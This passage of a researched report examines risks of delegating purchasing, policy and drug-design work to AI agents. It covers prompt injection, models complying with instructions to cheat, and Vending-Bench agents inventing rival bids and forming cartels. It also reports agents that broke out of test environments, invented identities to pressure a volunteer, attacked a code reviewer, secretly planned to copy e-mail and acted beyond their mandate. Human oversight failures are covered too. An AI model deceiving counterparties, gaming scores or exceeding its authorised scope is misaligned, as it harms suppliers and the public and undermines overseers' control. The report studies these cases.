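Developers say that newer models resist prompt injection better. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". That compares Opus 5 with Anthropic's earlier models, and a purchasing manager can't infer from it how often a determined supplier's injection attempts would succeed. Training against injection may also have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that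 one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to copy outgoing e-mail secretly to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection.

### When the principal wants the cheating

Some principals are happy for an agent to break the rules as long as they don't have to ask it to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic task, participants privately observed ten die rolls and were paid according to the number they reported for each, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. They could earn more by lying, and nobody could check an individual report.

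In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
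| Chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without spelling out how. The dial result may overstate deliberate cheating. The dial had seven settings, so a person who set it at random would have chosen strict accuracy only 14% of the time, and some participants may have seen a middle setting as a compromise rather than a lie. But changing the labels made little difference, which suggests that participants weren't simply confused by the wording. The clearest evidence of deliberate cheating comes from people who wrote explicit rules. A quarter of them cheated even though they had to specify every false report, which the researchers had not expected.

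A purchasing manager who tells an agent to "maximise savings" is in much the same position as a participant with the dial, because she can benefit if the agent invents a rival bid, even if she never asked it to.

In later experiments comparing machine and human agents, researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both, and recruited 975 others to carry them out. The people writing instructions asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, they asked for only slightly more from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of income and humans 85.0%.

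The agents' responses differed far more. Human agents followed roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions that called for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A manager who wants to mislead a supplier normally has to find an employee willing to do it, and delegating to a machine may remove that obstacle.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message. General reminders about fairness worked less well. Such specific bans are hard to rely on, because a company would have to anticipate each kind of cheating, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

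The stakes were only a few cents, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. The findings about people should hold for longer. In a supplementary study, principals who chose between agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones. A firm that chooses its negotiation software by reported savings could also favour dishonest agents without realising it.

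### What agents have done when running shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have watched agents run small businesses since 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of the experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost.

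In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and researching prices. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and the number of refunds tripled.

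The agents remained easy to lead astray. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few principals would think to include that law in a mandate. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It declared another employee chief executive after a colleague made an unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name.

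None of these employees needed hidden text or technical skill. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The company had not given the shopkeeper agent access to the payment system, so a person still had to make each purchase.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes how Andon Labs went from a vending machine to whole shops and cafés within about a year. Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea and also falsely claimed to have signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, plainly by mistake, while working through a list of countries on a website. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils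 Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes some of Luna's conduct as lying, but a model can make false statements out of confusion as well as deception.

Andon Labs' simulations provide stronger evidence of deception. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the ordinary test with an average of just over $8,000 and formed a price-fixing cartel in the competitive one.

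Newer models have not consistently behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports none of the deception the company had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices less often, but it earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned in Claude Fable 5, the next model the company tested. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

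Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also joined cartels, but it quoted real prices, refunded every customer and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive test.

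The tests don't show why the agents deceived their suppliers. They may have learned to do this in training, or they may have taken literally an instruction to do whatever it takes, in which case whoever wrote it would be partly responsible. Running the same models with an explicit ban on false quotes would help to distinguish between these explanations. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that the suppliers are simulated.

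### Unauthorised actions in 2026

The most serious known cases occurred while developers and governments were testing agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the main model was an internal research model and that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

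Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. An independent investigation by METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Either way, they were pursuing a score by means that OpenAI had not authorised, so the case combines specification gaming with action outside the agents' scope. Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

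The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

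Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Other models took none in their 44 runs. These are not reliable rates, because some agents found and reused accounts and materials that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent.

AISI's own mistakes help explain what happened. It had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so missing instructions and tasks that seemed impossible within scope can't be the whole explanation. AISI also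 can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Cases outside cyber tests would be more informative for ordinary principals, but they are less well documented. ITPro says that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, but it doesn't describe the agent's instructions or safeguards. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and had submitted a federal form after being told not to. If the account of the form is accurate, a clearer mandate would not have helped, because the mandate already prohibited submitting it.

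Anthropic (2026) describes another case, in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

Outsiders usually can't tell which cause led to a given incident. The security company Manifold Security has collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 24% of these reports fully disclosed the root cause. The median delay between the first action and disclosure was 70 days.

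### How far the evidence carries over

These cases don't show how often a company's own purchasing agent would misbehave. An agent with an e-mail account and a contract template could not have done most of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and its developer's filters would normally be on. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that all major US banks use agents and that none has had such an incident so far. But Cross cites a survey by Salt Security, which sells security software, in which about half of security and technology professionals reported confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Neither source gives a rate per task.

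The effect of very hard goals probably does carry over. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. In the packing-box example, the supplier can't sell below $80 without losing money. If the mandate demands $75, an honest agent would report that no deal is possible. But the agent could also invent a rival quote, as Fable 5 did, and the retailer could face a legal claim if the supplier found out. Inventing a quote requires only the e-mail account that the agent already uses for its job, so restricting an agent's tools protects much better against break-ins than against lies.

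Project Vend is the closest evidence on manipulation by counterparties. Anthropic's employees misled the AI shopkeeper largely for fun, and when the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* use the system, they also got free goods. A supplier has money at stake and can try many approaches, and one that works may also work on every other customer with the same agent. The shopkeepers were older models without added defences against manipulation, so a well-protected agent in 2026 should do better, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test with real suppliers.

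Drug-design agents meet fewer people who would gain from deceiving them, but they often have long tasks, difficult goals and broad access to data. Cragg warns that an agent sometimes bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine. A laboratory agent could leave failed tests out of an analysis, for example, which would be harder to notice than a strange purchase.

Agents that draft policy read comments from companies with a direct financial interest in the outcome, so prompt injection is a realistic concern even if the agents only write text. If they can also send requests or submit forms, a mistaken or unauthorised action could create legal obligations before an official has read the draft.

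## How many delegated decisions add up

A company can test its purchasing agent for false quotes, restrict its access and still be harmed by agents that stay within their mandates. An agent that overestimates next year's need for valves by 10% leaves its owner with a full warehouse, but if most agents in the industry make that mistake in the same week, valves run short, prices jump and factories stop. A manager who reviewed any one of those orders would find little to object to.

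### Why the errors of a thousand agents may not cancel out

Suppose *n* agents each forecast the price of cardboard. Their errors average zero and have variance *s*², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the average error is then

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. The table shows the average forecast's typical error (standard deviation) when a single agent's typical error is $10 a pallet.

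| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $3.18 | $7.07 |

If a thousand agents make unrelated errors, averaging their results nearly cancels the errors out. If the errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, half the variance of a single agent's error remains however many agents there are, so a thousand agents are about as good as two independent ones. Any bias that all the agents share, such as a tendency to overestimate, adds further error that averaging doesn't reduce at all.

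Correlated errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. Suppose one agent misses a harmful clause 10% of the time, and a second agent with the same miss rate reviews its work. Both miss the clause 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

People share errors too, because buyers read the same trade press and officials learn from the same textbooks. Delegation therefore makes the problem of shared errors worse only if agents are more alike than the people they replace.

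### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents that run on the same model will tend to share its errors. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, their account of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert warn that companies across many sectors rely on a few models with the same vulnerabilities. Using models from different developers reduces this risk less than one might expect.

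*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

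These percentages are not values of *r*. The closest measurement comes from a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that value, a thousand agents would be equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. The correlation may well be too high, though, because fit is subjective, and whenever the human rater had an unusual opinion, all the models appeared to make the same error.

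Faulty answer keys can have a similar effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one question all 37 gave the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Taking the majority answer from several models is a common safeguard, but it works less well when the models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models on legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A ministry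 that asks several models about a draft law could easily take their agreement as confirmation when they are making the same error.

As models become more accurate, they also become more alike, so a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. Shared mistakes aren't necessarily becoming more common, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. If the same is true of molecules or policy options, companies and governments that consult different models may still choose from similar lists.

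### When better software leads to worse choices overall

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as expected and is more accurate than the people it replaces. They modelled two firms hiring staff, but the reasoning also applies to suppliers.

Say two retailers choose among three suppliers, each with room for one more customer. Two suppliers are good and one is unreliable. Both retailers use the same software, which ranks the unreliable supplier first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. The retailer that chooses first takes the top supplier and the other takes the second, so one of them ends up with the unreliable supplier 40% of the time.

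Now each retailer instead uses its own human buyer, who is slightly less accurate than the software and ranks the unreliable supplier first 12% of the time and second 33% of the time. But if the buyers' errors are independent, the second buyer makes a fresh judgment of the two remaining suppliers, and the chance that either retailer gets the unreliable one falls to 37%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does best by adopting the shared algorithm whatever the other does, although the two together would do better if neither adopted it. The advantage of using separate buyers is small in this example, and much more accurate software would outweigh it.

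A shared algorithm can also lead every firm to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Small suppliers could face the same problem if every large buyer's agent rejects them.

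But the simulated firms were all filling the same job. If they had ranked applicants perfectly, they would all have rejected the same 75%, so the 20% figure is not in itself evidence of error. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who get offers have more choice.

### Agents that react to agents

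Shared errors become more dangerous when agents respond to each other. For example, orders for valves might rise by 1%, and purchasing agents might take this as a sign of a coming shortage. If each rise prompts another 0.8 times as large, orders level off at 5% above normal, but if each prompts another 1.1 times as large, orders are 57% above normal after 20 rounds. Agents that order once a minute would reach that level in 20 minutes. Human buyers who order once a week would take nearly five months, and somebody would probably ask why orders kept rising.

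The best-known precedent is the "flash crash" in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock market futures. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the first program caused.

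The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, while a language model might detect that a price is absurd and stop. But a spiral among AI agents could be harder to halt or reverse. A futures exchange can pause all trading at once, and stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash. Nobody can pause thousands of private e-mail negotiations, and a supplier that has started production can't easily cancel. Drug trials and public comment periods slow things down in the other two fields, so purchasing and pricing are where a spiral could most easily escalate before people can intervene. Nobody seems to have documented a comparable crash caused by language-model agents.

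### Losing the ability to check

A pause helps only if somebody can tell what has gone wrong, and people may lose that ability when they stop doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people the rare, difficult cases but takes away the routine practice that prepares them for those cases.

The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,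 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, which is also below the original rate. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill each doctor had practised more than 2,000 times. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out.

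An experiment on learning provides cleaner evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. On a test shortly afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The test measured only short-term learning, but this time a change in workload can't explain the difference.

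Neither study involved negotiators, chemists or officials. Walmart's buyers can't have lost much skill by giving contracts to software, because they rarely negotiated those contracts before. The larger risk is that junior staff will lose the routine contracts and simple regulations they learn from. A ministry that lets agents write all its simple rules would still have its experienced drafters for years, and might discover only when they retire that it has trained nobody to replace them.

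### Why holding back is expensive

A company could keep people in practice and have them review orders, but it alone would pay for this, while its competitors would share the benefit. Suppose ten retailers each spend $3 million a year on human review. Each one that stops raises the chance of an industry-wide shortage by 5 percentage points, and a shortage would cost every retailer $20 million. A retailer that stops saves $3 million and adds $1 million to its own expected losses, for a net gain of $2 million. But it also adds $1 million to the expected losses of each of the other nine. If all ten stop, each saves $3 million, but its expected losses rise by $10 million.

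Early adopters may also pull further ahead. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible feedback loop in which a firm uses the data from its agents' work to improve all of them at once. A competitor that waited for better evidence of safety could find it hard to catch up. The pressure to adopt early is weaker where a firm's mistakes mostly hurt the firm itself. A drug company that skips a toxicity test may only reach an expensive failure sooner.

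### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, and that this could end in human extinction. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. AI could remove that need, and anyone who kept people in charge would be at a competitive disadvantage. People would then lose influence over the economy, politics and culture together, because losing it in one makes it harder to keep in the others.

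*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might begin. In its scenario, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's share price collapses after its board overrules its AI's advice, and officials understand too little about the systems that run public services to change them. This can happen without the agents deceiving anyone, because they pursue measures of success that differ slightly from what is good for people, and the differences add up.

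### Would people still have wealth, votes and rights?

A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed, and workers can strike if it treats them badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil-rich states offer some support for this, since many need little tax and allow little democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the incentive that helped create them.

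*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, argues that people would keep economic power by owning things. If human work became worthless, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. Kulveit replied in the comments that the state has to enforce both property and taxation, so people would rely on it more just as it needed them less. The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state.

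Neither side can settle this from present evidence. But even if the objection is right, ownership may protect humanity as a whole from losing everything without protecting most individuals. Most people own little capital, and according to the critique itself, economic power will become much more concentrated.

Agents could also give more power to people who have little now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. The Estonian tool that found an error in a tax law shows that a single citizen can already check parliament's work. Agents would help less if rich people had better ones than everyone else. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and barely noticed.

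### How soon could AI replace people, and could they refuse?

AI may not remove the need for people as quickly as the argument implies. In summer 2025, participants in the symposium that Simon and colleagues describe thought agents were not yet advanced enough to be very useful or very worrying. Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still fail at many long tasks, and robots can't do much of the work in a laboratory. Slow adoption would leave more time to notice and correct problems, which is why the critique suggests putting off most work on this risk. But skills may disappear in the meantime, and a government that has lost its drafters can't quickly rebuild the office.

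Competition may also be easier to restrain than Kulveit and colleagues assume. The critique points out that only a few companies and countries lead in AI, that governments can regulate companies, and that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate. In trying to make the best case for the other side, it also identifies a serious obstacle. Two countries could each promise to limit their AI, but neither could verify the other's promise without inspecting its systems, and both would fear giving away secrets. This obstacle is much smaller within a single country, where a regulator can inspect all ten retailers.

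### Can power drain away without a fight?

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will remove it, while people keep their votes and official positions. Kulveit compares this to the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name, though the king no longer has much say over it. Another commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power was closer to a violent takeover than a gradual decline, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

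In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that such scenarios include the feedback that makes a loss of control worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political organisation and people's resistance to being told what to do. He still expects serious conflict rather than a safe future. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think resisting would become more difficult as states used AI to influence culture and people found it harder to organise.

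The most concrete disagreement is about whom an institution's agents would obey. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the heads of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could ask a truthful AI for a warning and then change its goals. Kulveit answers that an institution would build agents to serve the institution rather than its current leader. Officials might then approve whatever a government's agents produced, but if the agents served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Kulveit's critic replies that agents serving the state could pursue its official goals, which include protecting its people. That depends on someone writing those goals well, which is difficult because mandates always have gaps.

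Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely gradual disempowerment is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that, if developers succeed in getting AI to do what its users intend, a future in which all people lose power is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people hold nearly all of it. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about the probability but considers the risk important enough that more people should study it.

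## Whether human review catches an agent's errors

In experiments, people checking an AI system's output have missed many of its mistakes, and sometimes most of them. Yet most of the safeguards described so far end with a person who can reject the agent's work, such as a manager who approves a contract, a chemist who picks which molecules to make or an official who signs a rule. Companies and governments often treat this person as what makes delegation safe.

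### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a purchasing manager has to approve a 30-page supply contract that an agent negotiated, and one clause gives up her firm's right to sue over late deliveries. She can catch it only if she has time to read the whole contract and knows enough about contracts to see what the clause does. She also needs information from outside the contract, such as the limits of the agent's mandate and what the supplier gave in return. Finally, she needs the authority to reject the contract without being penalized for it. If her bonus depends on how many contracts she closes, or if she has to justify rejections but not approvals, she has a good reason to let a doubtful clause through.

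Even a little extra effort seems to make people less likely to correct an AI's errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

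Reviewers often lack information too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a reviewer is approving may not contain the information she needs. An e-mail to a consultant with a spreadsheet attached looks harmless unless she knows that the agent copied a supplier's confidential costs into the spreadsheet an hour earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched off approval prompts altogether, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

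Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers leave nearly all of this burden to users, who must supervise the agent while doing their own work. They add that relying on AI weakens the skills that supervision requires, as the studies of doctors and software developers in the previous section suggest. Managers may also underestimate the effort. Most developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload fell, and only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

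### How often people approve an agent's mistakes

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine didn't flag. An official reviewing a draft rule might accept a wrong speed limit, or fail to notice that the draft doesn't mention winter. The omission is probably harder to catch, because the draft has no sentence about winter for her to question.

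The largest direct test of agent supervision comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

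Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may not be entirely due to fatigue. But Anthropic's customers, working on real projects, approve 97% of approval requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, though customers can be carefully refusing at most 3% of them.

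Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40% of the time, or 32% if we exclude a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Participants still reported a high degree of control. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

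Training doesn't remove the problem. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. A real system with such a high error rate would soon lose its users' trust, and rarer errors might be harder to catch.

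Experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

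Other studies found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong AI advice led them to change a correct judgement in only about 7% of 560 assessments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their real work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a lawyer reviewing contracts in her own field will do better than a paid tester.

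Policy drafters often work outside their own field. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants used a chatbot for cybersecurity policy tasks. It gave good advice on the first three tasks and, without warning, bad advice on the last two. Participants did not easily notice the change, especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. Officials are in a similar position when a drafting tool makes an error after a month of reliable work.

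### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers can also reject good work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have ignored or overruled a lot of good advice.

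Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

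Most of those experiments used older systems that classified things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

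The experiments don't show that a firm would do better without reviewers. They cover many kinds of teamwork, and few isolate a reviewer who can only accept or reject. They also measure average performance, while a reviewer may be there mainly to prevent rare disasters. They are evidence against having a person redo every judgement of an agent that is better at the task. Teams that divided the work did better in the 2026 analysis, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the division of work may not be the cause. In purchasing, the manager could leave the price calculations to the agent and check information the agent can't access, such as whether the supplier let the firm down last year.

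Governments have relied on human review with little evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies and vendors to escape blame for a faulty algorithm.

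Experiments with language models since then mostly support his first claim, but policy has changed little. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy, including the White House's framework and new state legislation.

### When review is worth its cost

Whether to pay for review depends on four numbers. If an agent makes a harmful error with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, an uncaught error costs *L* and a review costs *c*, review pays when

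*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If 1% of the agent's contracts contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors and each missed error loses the firm $50,000, then each review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300 on average. A reviewer paid $60 an hour could spend up to five hours on a contract before the review cost more than it saved. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of sound contracts, and each rejection loses the firm $1,000, that adds about $20 to the cost of each review, *c*.

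*d* falls when reviewers have too much to do, although the formula treats it as fixed. The table is for one reviewer who costs $600 a day. The catch rates are invented, though the lowest equals the rate Anthropic measured after 50 requests.

| Contracts a day | Errors caught | Saving per contract | Cost per contract | Errors caught in 100 days | Errors missed in 100 days |
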